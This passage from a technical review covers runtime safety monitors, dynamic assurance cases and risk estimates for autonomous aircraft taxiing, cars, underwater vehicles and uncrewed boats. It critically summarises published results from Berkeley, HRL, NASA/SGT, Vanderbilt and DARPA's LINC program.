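The delay in step 4 gives the aircraft time to react. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. For each segment, the software skipped five time steps and looked at the next ten. It labelled the segment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of them, so that a brief deviation didn't count as a failure.

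The team ran 500 simulations and trained decision trees on the results. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, such as whether it is after noon. Methods that try to fit the data exactly would have worked poorly because of the noise and the number of combinations. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and whether there are skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. The team also weighted the errors so that the trees would miss fewer dangerous situations but raise more false alarms.

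The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This pattern matches the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand.

With this monitor installed, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The team added skid marks to the features and lengthened the segments to ten time steps. The second monitor learned to raise an alarm after ten steps on skid marks. A simple controller standing in for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control once the marks ended.

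Torfah and colleagues illustrate these results with individual runs and do not report how often the monitors missed failures or raised false alarms, so it is hard to say how good the monitors were. The simulator also supplied the skid-mark data, whereas a real aircraft would need a map of the marks or a way to detect them. The statistical guarantee for this type of learning is that the monitor will probably be right on most runs if real runs resemble the simulated ones.

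One possible improvement is active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which simulation to run next. This usually needs less data but gives weaker statistical guarantees. Three of the Berkeley group's researchers, Junges, Seshia and Torfah, published further work on active learning in 2024, which is cited in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026).

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

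The skid marks were in the simulator from the start, but the first Berkeley monitor couldn't respond to them because nobody had included them as a feature. If the simulator hadn't drawn them, running more simulations would not have revealed the problem. VerifAI can still discover a rule that nobody knew, such as the first monitor's rule that clear afternoons were dangerous, as long as the rule involves features that somebody listed.

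HRL's model monitor is better at detecting unusual motion whose cause was not listed in advance. Mud, a flat tyre or a heavy trailer would all make the vehicle move differently from what the equations predict, and the monitor should detect the difference once it exceeds the tolerance. The vehicle may already be sliding by then, whereas a monitor with information about the mud could have slowed it down beforehand.

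Hazards that don't change the vehicle's motion are harder to detect. If a planner routes the MRZR across a newly dug trench, the vehicle can follow the path and satisfy both of HRL's monitors until its front wheels drop into the trench. The guarantee covers whether the vehicle follows the waypoints, not whether the planner chose safe ones. A constant 3-metre error in a position sensor could also go unnoticed, because successive positions would still fit the equations while the vehicle drove 3 metres to one side of its path.

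Pennsylvania's second monitor has some of the breadth of HRL's, since it tests the underwater vehicle's motion against a model rather than checking specifically for a stuck fin. But it was not very good at detecting that A₂ had failed, with an area under the curve of only 0.68. The combined confidence also covers only the assumptions in the formula. If the model leaves out fishing nets, the confidence can stay at 0.95 while the vehicle heads into one. The limit on overestimates doesn't protect against this, because the proof that the assumptions guarantee safety also leaves out nets.

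For environments that are largely unknown, Torfah and colleagues propose using software to search for a condition that the vehicle can check with its sensors and that is enough to guarantee safety. Nobody would first have to list everything the vehicle might encounter. The researchers describe the work so far as very preliminary, and it would still need realistic models of what the sensors can detect.

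## Updating the safety argument and the risk estimate during operation

A vehicle's safety argument depends on many proofs and tests, each with its own assumptions. When a monitor reports lower confidence in one assumption, the vehicle also has to determine which safety claims this weakens and by how much. An assurance case records these dependencies as a tree. The top-level claim might be "the aircraft will not leave the side of the runway while taxiing". The narrower claims below it together imply it, for example that the network's position estimates are accurate enough, that the controller steers correctly when they are, and that the brakes work. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report or a proof.

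Traditionally, engineers finish this tree before the vehicle enters service, and a regulator reads it. In a dynamic assurance case, monitor outputs change confidence in the tree's claims while the vehicle operates. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai developed much of this idea at NASA's Ames Research Center. They worked there for SGT Inc. (later part of KBR), one of the program's air teams.

### Passing a monitor's output up the argument

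In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) attach a condition to each piece of conditional evidence. In one example, for an underwater vehicle, the novelty score of the network's input must stay below 20. Software checks the conditions against live data and colours the evidence green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty, or red for little or no confidence.

Rules then pass the colours up the tree. A claim that needs all its sub-claims is green only if they are all green. A strict rule turns the claim red if any sub-claim is red, while a permissive rule does so only if no sub-claim is green. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's position estimates become doubtful while the controller and brakes are fine. The top claim turns red under the strict rule but not under the permissive one.

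The strict rule is the logical choice because the argument needs all three sub-claims, but it produces more false alarms as the number of monitors grows. The program's target was 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence in one assurance case. If each piece had its own monitor, each monitor independently raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, and the top claim needed every piece, the top claim would be wrongly marked red about 10% of the time.

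Denney and colleagues don't want monitors to rewrite the safety argument, because they consider an argument that needs changing after operation to have been invalid from the start. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* adds that arguments exist mainly to convince people, so engineers should revise them between missions. During a mission, the vehicle needs something a computer can act on, such as a probability.

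### An assurance measure for a taxiing aircraft

The SGT researchers call the statement they want to be true an assurance property, and the probability that it is true an assurance measure. Their first version covered only the neural network in TaxiNet, Boeing's runway-following system. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, predicted the error in the network's cross-track estimate using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar images produce similar errors. The predicted error is

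E′ = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

Here X is a set of images on which the network's errors, E, are known, X′ is the new image, and K measures the similarity between images. If there is one known image, with an error of 0.4 metres and a similarity of 0.9 to the new image, the predicted error is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 metres. The variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its value without the known image. If the similarity is zero, the known image changes neither the prediction nor the variance.

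The researchers fitted the method to 600 simulated images taken at noon in clear and overcast weather. On other images from those conditions, 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected in theory. The uncertainty rose in fog and at 6 p.m., so it might be useful for detecting novel inputs. But it was also high for about the first 350 images of a clear noon run, and some errors there were outside the predicted range. Asaadi and colleagues suspected they had sampled too few images of that kind.

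The later version covers the whole system, because the aircraft can be 3 metres off the centreline even when the network estimates that distance correctly. Its property, AssuredTaxi, is that the true cross-track error, CTE_a, is less than 2 metres in either direction, and its measure is the probability of this, Pr(|CTE_a| < 2 m).

The model behind this measure is a dynamic Bayesian network, which describes how uncertain quantities depend on one another and on their values a moment earlier. It divides the runway lengthwise into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline and one on each side reaching to the edge of the pavement. At each step, the software does the following:

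1. It starts with the probability, from the previous step, that the aircraft is in each strip.
2. It predicts the aircraft's movement from a table learned in simulation. The table gives the chance of each new strip, given the old strip and TaxiNet's last estimates of position and heading.
3. It takes account of the new camera image. A collection of 280 decision trees assigns the image a probability for each strip, and an outlier detector signals when the image is not a reliable guide.
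4. It adds up the probabilities of the seven inner strips.

If the two outer strips have probabilities of 3% and 9%, the measure is 0.88. The software also predicts about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds, without new observations. The researchers based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway sideways after crossing the 2-metre line.

The claim fails when the probability of being outside the line reaches 30%. The researchers set this threshold using their industry partners' engineering judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The model is meant to fall back on a uniform distribution when its observations are unlike its data. With nine equally likely strips, the two outer ones add up to only 22%, so the claim would still hold even when the model's output gave no information about where the aircraft was. The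 outlier detector would therefore need a separate way to trigger a stop command.

In simulation, the researchers compared the measure with TaxiNet's own estimate. The first figure in each pair is the share of 2-metre violations detected, and the second is the share of acceptable positions accepted.

| TaxiNet's training conditions | Test conditions | TaxiNet's own estimate | Assurance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
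| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% / 83% | 100% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% / 87% | 100% / 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% / 100% | 99% / 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% / 100% | 80% / 98% |

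The fourth row stands out because TaxiNet missed nearly every violation and the measure caught nearly all of them. The measure's advantage may come partly from its data. The researchers built the model from about 37,000 images of the conditions used to train both versions of TaxiNet, so it may have learned from overcast afternoons that the second version had never seen. The decision trees are a second learned component that uses the same camera as TaxiNet. In the last row, the measure missed a fifth of the violations.

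The researchers said they were "cautiously optimistic" and that a shortage of useful data was one of their main difficulties. Their software turned the measure into commands to continue, slow down or stop. They also gave the safety observers a display of the measure in Boeing's system.

The Gaussian process required too much computation to use directly on images, so the later version uses decision trees. The coarse strips keep the rest of the calculation small.

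### ReSonAte and the bow-tie diagram

The assurance measure gives the probability that the aircraft is near the centreline, but not how often an accident follows when it isn't. Vanderbilt's ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems) estimates accident rates from a bow-tie diagram, a standard hazard-analysis tool. Each threat on the left of the diagram could lead to a hazardous event in the middle, called the top event, which could lead to the consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the top event, and barriers on the right stop it from becoming an accident.

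An ordinary bow-tie has fixed probabilities. ReSonAte makes them depend on conditions that the vehicle monitors. For one threat and one preventive barrier, the calculation is

rate of top event = rate of threat × (1 − probability that the barrier works in the current conditions)

In the table's invented example, the threat is an obstacle in the vehicle's path, the preventive barrier is a camera-based system that steers around it, and the recovery barrier is an emergency brake.

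| | Clear | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.1 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| Preventive barrier works | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Top event | 0.001 per hour | 0.02 per hour |
| Recovery barrier works | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Accident | 0.0001 per hour | 0.006 per hour |

In poor visibility, the preventive barrier's chance of failure rises from 1% to 20%, so the top event becomes 20 times as frequent. The accident rate rises 60-fold because poor visibility also weakens the other barrier. If accidents occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). Over ten hours, that is about 0.1% in clear conditions and 5.8% in poor visibility.

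Making the probabilities conditional also corrects an error in the long-run average. If visibility is poor 10% of the time, the preventive barrier fails 2.9% of the time on average and the recovery barrier 12%, and multiplying these averages gives 0.00035 accidents per hour. Calculating each condition separately and then averaging gives 0.00069, about twice as many, because the barriers tend to fail together. An unmonitored condition can still cause the same error.

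*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied ReSonAte to a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. The threats were vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path, and their assumed frequency depended on the type of road. Two preventive barriers depended on the camera images, which the car checked with detectors for blur, blocked lenses and out-of-distribution inputs. The recovery barrier depended on rain and the radar.

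The output m of the novelty detector enters the formula for the preventive barriers through the factor

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.049(m − 5.754)))

This is 0.57 when m is 0, 0.33 when m is 20 (the detector's alarm threshold) and 0.10 when m is 50. The risk estimate therefore starts to rise before the novelty alarm goes off, and it keeps rising afterwards. Other factors account for the blur and blockage detectors and for sensor failures.

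On the vehicle, ReSonAte does little more than look up stored probabilities and multiply them. Estimating those probabilities beforehand takes much more computation because it requires simulating many scenes with bad weather and faulty sensors. Ramakrishna and colleagues developed two methods that use earlier results to find risky scenes to simulate. Random Neighborhood Search looks for more scenes near a risky one, and Guided Bayesian Optimization builds a statistical model of where the risk is high. Each method chose 250 scenes.

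| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 56% | 309 minutes |
| Random search | 66% | 323 minutes |
| Halton sequence (evenly spread) | 71% | 315 minutes |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 332 minutes |
| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 897 minutes |

Guided Bayesian Optimization found the highest share of high-risk scenes, but only about 15 an hour, compared with 38 for Random Neighborhood Search and 31 for plain random search. Retraining the car's network on 50 of the high-risk scenes reduced the number of test scenes with traffic violations or collisions from 11 to 6 out of 80.

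These percentages don't measure ReSonAte's accuracy, because its own risk estimate is part of the score that defines a high-risk scene. The threshold was also relative, set at the 95th percentile of the calibration scenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues found few violations even in high-risk scenes, which they attributed to a well-trained network and a working emergency brake. That explanation is not very reassuring, since an accurate risk estimate should already account for a working brake. The scores may still be good enough to rank scenes, but an operator couldn't read them as accident rates.

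Vanderbilt also applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle. Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy* describes a plug-in that estimates the likelihood of collision from data recorded during a simulation.

### Where the probabilities come from

ReSonAte's probabilities come from simulation, so they inherit the simulator's mistakes about rain, blur and the behaviour of other drivers. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, start from tests and then update the probabilities with operational data. If a barrier worked in s of t tests and then in y of n operations, the new estimate of its reliability is

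(s + y) / (t + n)

In their example, which uses invented numbers, a barrier disengages TaxiNet when the centreline markings are obscured. The barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft drift further before disengaging TaxiNet, to get more traffic through the runway. The barrier then fails the original requirement in 4 of 10 taxi operations, which lowers its estimated success rate to 30 of 42, or 71%. The estimated probability of obscured markings also rises, from 10 in 200 (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%).

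With both changes, the probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 taxi operations. Denney and Pai divide the new figure by the approved one to get a risk ratio, here 1.49. The ratio shows the increase even though the official risk category stays at "low". If the operator also delays emergency braking, the ratio rises to about 15 and the risk exceeds the safety target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift".

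However, the example's counting is inconsistent. The other six operations count as successes for the barrier, even though the markings were supposedly obscured only four times. If so, the barrier was needed only four times and failed each time, which would lower its reliability to 24/36, or 67%, and raise the risk further. Real operational data would pose the same problem, because someone has to decide when a barrier was needed.

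Rare events are harder to check. Denney and Pai mention a target of one runway departure per million taxi operations. Demonstrating that directly, with 95% confidence, would take about three million operations with no departures. Individual barriers are easier to test because they are needed more often, but the overall figure then depends on the model that combines them. Denney and Pai acknowledge "legitimate concerns" about such numbers and suggest that relative measures like the risk ratio partly avoid them. This is reasonable for an error that doubles both the old and new estimates, since it cancels out of the ratio, but the ratio won't reflect a growing threat that is missing from the diagram.

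### What to do with a changing number

What to do with a risk estimate depends partly on how quickly someone has to act. A taxiing aircraft may have two seconds, so its software has to turn the estimate into a command. In *Designing Safe Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna likewise feeds ReSonAte's estimate to a decision manager that can, for example, select a different controller. In both cases, someone has to choose a threshold in advance. The abstract for *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a DATE conference session, describes that choice as a moral decision about which risks are acceptable.

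Between missions there is time to find out why the number changed. Denney and colleagues' 2023 talk compares the accident risk with the safety target and with the performance of the individual barriers:

- If a threat becomes more frequent or a barrier less reliable but the risk stays below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the risk.
- If the risk exceeds the target, the design is probably unsafe. Engineers should reassess it and add protection, and in most such cases the operator should stop using the system.
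- If the threats and barriers perform as expected but the risk still rises, the design is incomplete, even if the risk is below the target.

The last rule is useful because it can reveal a threat missing from the diagram, but only after enough accidents or near misses to show that the risk has risen.

An estimate based on a lot of past evidence can also respond too slowly to new evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that detected 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests, or 95.7%. The paper's monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half the nearby cones. If an ordinary update added ten frames with four violations to the test counts, the figure would fall only to 95.5%.

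They therefore split confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Good frames gradually reduce the uncertainty, while violations immediately move belief to disbelief. In simulation, belief fell promptly after violations and recovered slowly. However, the result no longer follows the ordinary rules for updating a probability, so it is harder to check against observed failure rates. The monitor also needs a count of the cones the network missed. The simulator supplied that count, but a real car would need another source.

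To prevent unstable reactions, Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. Waiting is acceptable when a fleet manager is deciding whether to restrict where vehicles may drive, but not when an aircraft is near the edge of the runway. Herd and colleagues expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries to a live feed, and engineers to use falling confidence as a signal to collect data and retrain the network.

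For vehicles far from their operators, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, propose connecting the assurance case to the ground control system that already monitors the vehicle.

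## Monitoring and recovery on undersea and surface vehicles

Operators often cannot contact a submersible. Seawater absorbs radio signals within a short distance, which cuts the vehicle off from satellite navigation and its control station, and sound carries messages only slowly. The vehicle must estimate its position largely from its speed and heading, and small errors accumulate over a long mission. Much of its information about its surroundings comes from sonar, which builds noisy images from echoes. When DARPA reported on phase 1, Neema mentioned these problems with navigation, sensing and communications, and added that things move much more slowly under water.

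Stopping was enough for the car and the taxiing aircraft, but a submersible that switches off its motors drifts with the current, and its operators may not know where it is. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018) note in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* that recovering one manually is often extremely difficult. The usual fallback is to rise to the surface, where radio and satellite navigation work again. But surfacing takes battery power and, on some vehicles, working vertical thrusters, and the vehicle may come up among ships.

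The slow pace gives a monitor more time. Ruchkin and colleagues describe the University of Pennsylvania's version of the program's undersea problem, in which the neural controller issued a command only once every two seconds. The braking car in Vanderbilt's tests received 40 camera frames in that time.

### Following a pipeline without a map

Northrop Grumman's challenge was to inspect seafloor infrastructure with a submersible that had to follow a set path without a prior map of the area. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania both worked on versions in which the infrastructure was a pipeline. Pennsylvania based its limits of 10 and 50 metres from the pipe on the range of the side-looking sonar, so "safe" meant keeping the pipe in view, a milder requirement than avoiding a collision.

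Karsai and colleagues show two learned components working in sequence in the Northrop Grumman vehicle. A perception network interprets the sonar data. A second network receives six numbers, including two about the pipe and two about obstacles, and chooses a speed and heading, which a conventional controller carries out. The Vanderbilt team verified that the second network would not steer the vehicle into an obstacle, but only over one control step. A vehicle can complete that step without a collision and still be too close to an obstacle to turn away on the next.

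DARPA reported that the learned components significantly reduced the time and energy the submersible needed for its phase 1 test mission. The vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of detailed, multi-step instructions, and it combined what would typically have been several missions into one. DARPA gave no figures and did not say whether the test took place at sea or in a simulator. The gains it described were in efficiency, so they are weak evidence of how well the monitors worked.

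For phase 2, Neema planned to cover more hazards, make the technology more robust to changes in the environment, and improve how vehicles respond to contingencies. Little has been published about what the Northrop Grumman vehicle then did. The most detailed undersea results come from Vanderbilt's simulations of a different vehicle, the BlueROV2, published in September 2021, when phase 3 should have been under way.

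### Building the network and its monitor together

Vanderbilt built its undersea software with the ALC toolchain (Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems). The process has five main steps:

1. Engineers draw the vehicle as a diagram of connected blocks, and the toolchain generates the skeleton of the software that links them.
2. A simulator runs many missions with different settings for the vehicle and its environment, and the toolchain stores the data.
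3. The toolchain trains the neural network on these data.
4. It deploys the trained network and builds a monitor for it.
5. Engineers test the result on further missions, measuring, for example, how far the vehicle strays from the ideal path.

Building the monitor and the network together keeps them matched. If engineers retrain a network on images of murky water but keep the old monitor, the monitor will still raise alarms in conditions that the new network can handle. Engineers can use the toolchain's records to repeat any earlier step.

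Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, applied the whole design process to a simulated submersible that followed a pipe using a forward-looking camera. They compared several network designs and pipeline shapes.

The project also produced a Simplex monitor that calculates, as the vehicle moves, every position it could reach in the next moments. Karsai and colleagues demonstrated it on a tenth-scale race car. A neural network steered the car from camera images at 1 metre per second. Whenever the reachable positions touched an obstacle, a backup controller took over and drove at 0.7 metres per second. The car collided with obstacles only when it ran without the monitor. The check added 7 to 20 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2. That would be a minor load for a submersible, but the monitor would still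 need a good model of how the vehicle moves in a current.

### How the BlueROV2 chooses what to do

The BlueROV2 is a small underwater robot that a person normally steers through a cable. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) made a simulated one autonomous. One neural network identifies a pipe in side-scan sonar images, another removes noise from the sonar that measures the distance to obstacles, and a third checks for failing thrusters. The planning software uses their outputs to set the heading, speed and depth.

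A behaviour tree then selects the vehicle's task. Behaviour trees come from computer games, where they control characters. The software works through the tree at a fixed rate, typically once a second, and each node returns a status of running, success or failure. A sequence node runs its branches in order. A selector node tries its branches in order of priority and runs the first one that applies. Engineers can add a new reaction as a branch without rewriting the rest, which is harder with the traditional alternative, a diagram of states and transitions.

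On the BlueROV2, a selector called Priorities holds the missions and six failsafes. A failsafe higher in the table interrupts anything below it.

| Failsafe | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Charge at or below a set level | Surface |
| Sensor failure | A sensor stops working, such as one that measures thruster speed | Surface |
| Obstacle standoff | An obstacle is closer than the mission allows | Abandon the mission and surface, avoiding obstacles |
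| Return home | The battery holds just enough to get back | Return home |
| Geofence | The vehicle reaches its maximum distance from home | Return home |
| Pipe lost | No sign of the pipe for 120 seconds | Circle until the pipe reappears |

Obstacle avoidance runs in a separate branch and sets the final heading, so the vehicle continues to avoid obstacles while it surfaces. When it has to go around an obstacle during a pipe inspection, it avoids crossing the pipe if possible, because the side-scan sonar could then lose track of the pipe.

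The return-home rule resembles the braking rule for the car. The vehicle has to turn back while it can still reach home, and that point depends on a model. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1 metre per second through still water. Against a current of 0.3 metres per second, it would advance at only 0.7 metres per second, and the trip home would take 43% more time and energy. If the rule were based on still water, the vehicle would turn back too late.

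A novelty monitor checks the sonar images that go to the pipe-finding network. If the monitor's reading rises, the tree slows the vehicle to its minimum forward speed. If the reading rises further, the tree stops using the network's estimate of the pipe's position. Once the reading returns to normal, the vehicle uses the estimate again and resumes full speed.

This graded response suits an ambiguous warning. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* lists three possible explanations for such an alarm: a rare but legitimate input, a new kind of input, or training examples that were not independent draws from the same source. If the alarm is false, slowing down wastes some battery and time, but much less than surfacing would. Stojcsics and colleagues do not report how often this sonar monitor missed bad images or slowed the vehicle unnecessarily, because their experiments focused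 on the thrusters.

### Finding the failing thruster

Engineers have long used fault detection and isolation, which means detecting a failure and identifying the part that failed. Aircraft with electronic flight controls depend on it, and researchers have studied it for the electric power systems of future US Navy ships. The BlueROV2 is a good candidate for this technique because it has more thrusters than it needs. Four thrusters set at 45 degrees move it horizontally, and two move it vertically.

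The detection network receives 13 numbers each second: the command to each thruster, each thruster's speed, and the requested change of heading. It has 22 possible outputs. One means all the thrusters are healthy, with at least 90% of normal efficiency, and another means a vertical thruster is failing. Each of the other 20 identifies one of the four horizontal thrusters and its remaining efficiency, either below 50% or in one of four 10-point bands from 50% to 90%.

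What happens next depends on the fault:

- For a mild fault in a horizontal thruster (50% to 90%), the software weakens the opposite thruster to match. If seaweed reduces one to 63%, the network should report the 60–70% band, and the software sets the other to the middle of the band, 65%. The vehicle then loses some thrust but no longer pulls to one side.
- For a severe fault (below 50%), perhaps from a fishing net or a broken blade, the software switches off both thrusters in the pair. The vehicle continues with half its horizontal thrust.
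- For a vertical thruster, the software only raises a warning, and the vehicle surfaces if the warning persists. Weakening the healthy thruster to match could leave the vehicle without enough thrust to surface.

A wrong answer from the network could make the software weaken or switch off a healthy thruster, so a monitor assesses each answer first. It uses the method behind Vanderbilt's traffic-sign monitor to give every possible answer a p-value. Credibility is the p-value of the network's own answer, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other answers. For example, if the network's answer has a p-value of 0.4 and the highest among the others is 0.05, credibility is 0.4 and confidence is 0.95.

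An "assurance evaluator" combines these into a single score and accepts the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Stojcsics and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones on eight test sequences, and arrived at

score = 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence

with a threshold of −0.1. The example scores 0.36 − 0.285 = 0.075 and passes.

The minus sign is odd, because the paper says high credibility with high confidence is preferred. For example, if an answer has a credibility of only 0.15 and its strongest rival has a p-value of 0.05, the score is −0.15 and the evaluator rejects the answer. If the rival has a p-value of 0.5, the score rises to −0.015 and the evaluator accepts the answer, even though another fault fits the data better. The formula may have worked on those test sequences, but it would need checking on other data before anyone relied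 on it.

### What happened in simulation

The team collected training data from 349 simulated missions, each with 280 usable seconds. The network gave the right answer on 92.6% of the validation data, but the team had shuffled the individual seconds before setting some aside for validation, so both sets contained moments from the same missions. On new missions with sharper turns, meant to represent a more hazardous environment, the network was right only 84% of the time.

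The table compares three ways of using its outputs on these harder missions. The last column follows from the accuracy, recall and rejection rates that Stojcsics and colleagues report.

| Method | Answers rejected | Right answers kept | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| Network's own certainty score, threshold 0.99 | 81% | 21% | 4% |
| Monitor and evaluator | 13% | 98% | 5.5% |

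The monitor and evaluator did well, filtering out about 70% of the wrong answers while losing very few right ones. The comparison with the network's own score is less informative than it looks, because the 0.99 threshold is very strict and a lower one would have kept more right answers.

When the evaluator rejects an answer, the software treats the vehicle as healthy and carries on, whereas a Simplex design would act on the rejection. Carrying on is reasonable if the rejections are brief, since another answer arrives a second later. It is riskier for a fault outside the 22 categories, such as damage to two thrusters at once, because the monitor might correctly reject every answer while the vehicle continued its mission without compensating for either thruster.

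The team then tested whether the whole system helped the vehicle complete missions despite faults. They ran 60 scenarios, three for each of the 20 fault categories, with and without the recovery software. In each scenario, the vehicle had to visit five waypoints within 150 seconds, and one horizontal thruster lost efficiency along the way.

| | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Missions not completed | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
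| Average distance from the planned path, all faults | 5.75 m | 2.0 m |
| Average time to complete, finished missions only | 90.6 s | 88.2 s |

The paper gives a lower average distance with recovery, 1.63 metres, but this excludes the two fault categories in which the vehicle never finished. Its average without recovery includes such failures. The table averages all 20 categories in both cases, which is a fairer comparison and still shows a large improvement.

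In one run, the front left thruster dropped to 41% efficiency in the middle of a turn. Without recovery, the vehicle could not make its last right turn. With recovery, the network identified the fault within a second, the software switched off both front thrusters, and the vehicle finished the course. The average time from fault to response was 2.4 seconds. The slowest category, which averaged 8.4 seconds, was a fault that left a rear thruster working at 86.5% and hardly affected the mission.

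All six failures in runs with recovery enabled came from severe faults in the rear thrusters. Switching off the rear pair apparently left the vehicle unable to complete the course in time. Slow detection was not the cause, since the software responded within about two seconds on average. The tree could have made the vehicle surface, but Stojcsics and colleagues' rule for severe faults is to continue the mission at lower speed.

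These were all simulations, and the team left the move to a real BlueROV2 for later work. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists a small mobile robot as the project's demonstrator, with sonars, lidars and movement similar to an underwater vehicle's. It reports no sea-trial results.

The recovery method would not transfer easily to Northrop Grumman's Iver3. Torpedo-shaped vehicles like the Iver3 have one main propeller and steer with fins, so they have no opposite thruster to rebalance. Stojcsics and colleagues point out that such vehicles need different techniques for detecting faults and redistributing control. Engineers could reuse the monitor and the behaviour tree but would have to redesign the responses to propulsion faults.

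### Controllers that relearn the vehicle

The BlueROV2's designers listed the faults in advance and chose a response to each. DARPA's next program in this area aimed at unanticipated damage and conditions. Its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), offered up to $24 million for controllers that keep ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots under control after such changes.

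One of its examples is a very long ship in the Suez Canal. In a strong crosswind, the pilot speeds up to keep the ship steerable, but the faster flow of water around the hull pulls the ship to one side. When the pilot corrects, the pull switches to the other side, and the ship swings back and forth until it runs aground. The ship's designers had not anticipated this behaviour, so neither the pilot nor the displays had a model of it.

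A LINC controller continually compares the vehicle's movements with a learned model of how it should move. If the difference might threaten stability or control, the controller updates the model and changes how it steers. HRL's model monitor instead triggers a fail-safe action and leaves its equations unchanged. LINC's approach would be more useful on a vehicle that has no good fail-safe action, or whose behaviour has changed permanently.

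An adaptive controller is also harder to assure, because proofs and tests of the original controller no longer cover one that has changed its own rules. The controller may also misidentify the cause of a change. DARPA's call warns that an adaptive controller can damage the vehicle by adjusting to false readings from a failed sensor. Proposers therefore had to cross-check sensors against one another and recalculate the vehicle's safe operating limits as it changed. For the first phase, DARPA planned to judge the controllers by how long they took to complete trials and how many upsets or failures occurred, which would measure their performance but not prove them safe.

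That phase was to use a small tracked Army robot with a water tank on top. Testers could drain the tank by remote control, changing the robot's weight and balance while it drove over slopes and loose ground. They could also switch off some sensors, so the software had to infer the missing information from the others.

### Live tests with uncrewed boats

Two industrial teams tested LINC on the water. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a controller called FALCON. ASDNews' *Aurora's Adaptive Control Architecture Demos Success* (2024) describes early tests in which an uncrewed boat held its position beside another vessel and made an automated passage in a Suez Canal scenario. The team had been using 1.5-metre boats and then added a 5-metre one.

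Aurora Flight Sciences reports that in a late 2025 test, a 1.5-metre boat had to keep a steady position relative to the 5-metre one. The test represented underway replenishment, in which one ship passes supplies to another as they sail side by side. The hazards were wind, a failed thruster and a simulation of the suction that occurs when water speeds up between two hulls. In the assisted mode, a person steered while the software compensated for the hazards. In the guided mode, the person set the desired speed and position, and the software steered. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* gives the recovery time for the assisted mode.

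| Control | Time within the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 63% | baseline |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

The guided mode cut the time outside the safe zone from 37% to 6%. That is a large improvement on real water, but 6% of an hour-long transfer is still more than three minutes out of position. Aurora's account omits the number of runs and operators and the size of the safe zone. The comparison is with a person steering by hand, and a conventional autopilot might have achieved much of the same gain, so the figures don't show how much came from learning the boat's changed behaviour. Aurora planned another demonstration for the following summer.

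The second team, Saab and Purdue University, developed a similar controller called RefleXAI. Saab reports testing its ability to hold position beside another vessel despite strong wind or mechanical failures, but gives no figures. Saab used a WAM-V 16 as its test boat and planned to move to the Enforcer 3, a converted Combat Boat 90 that remote operators would control with RefleXAI's help.

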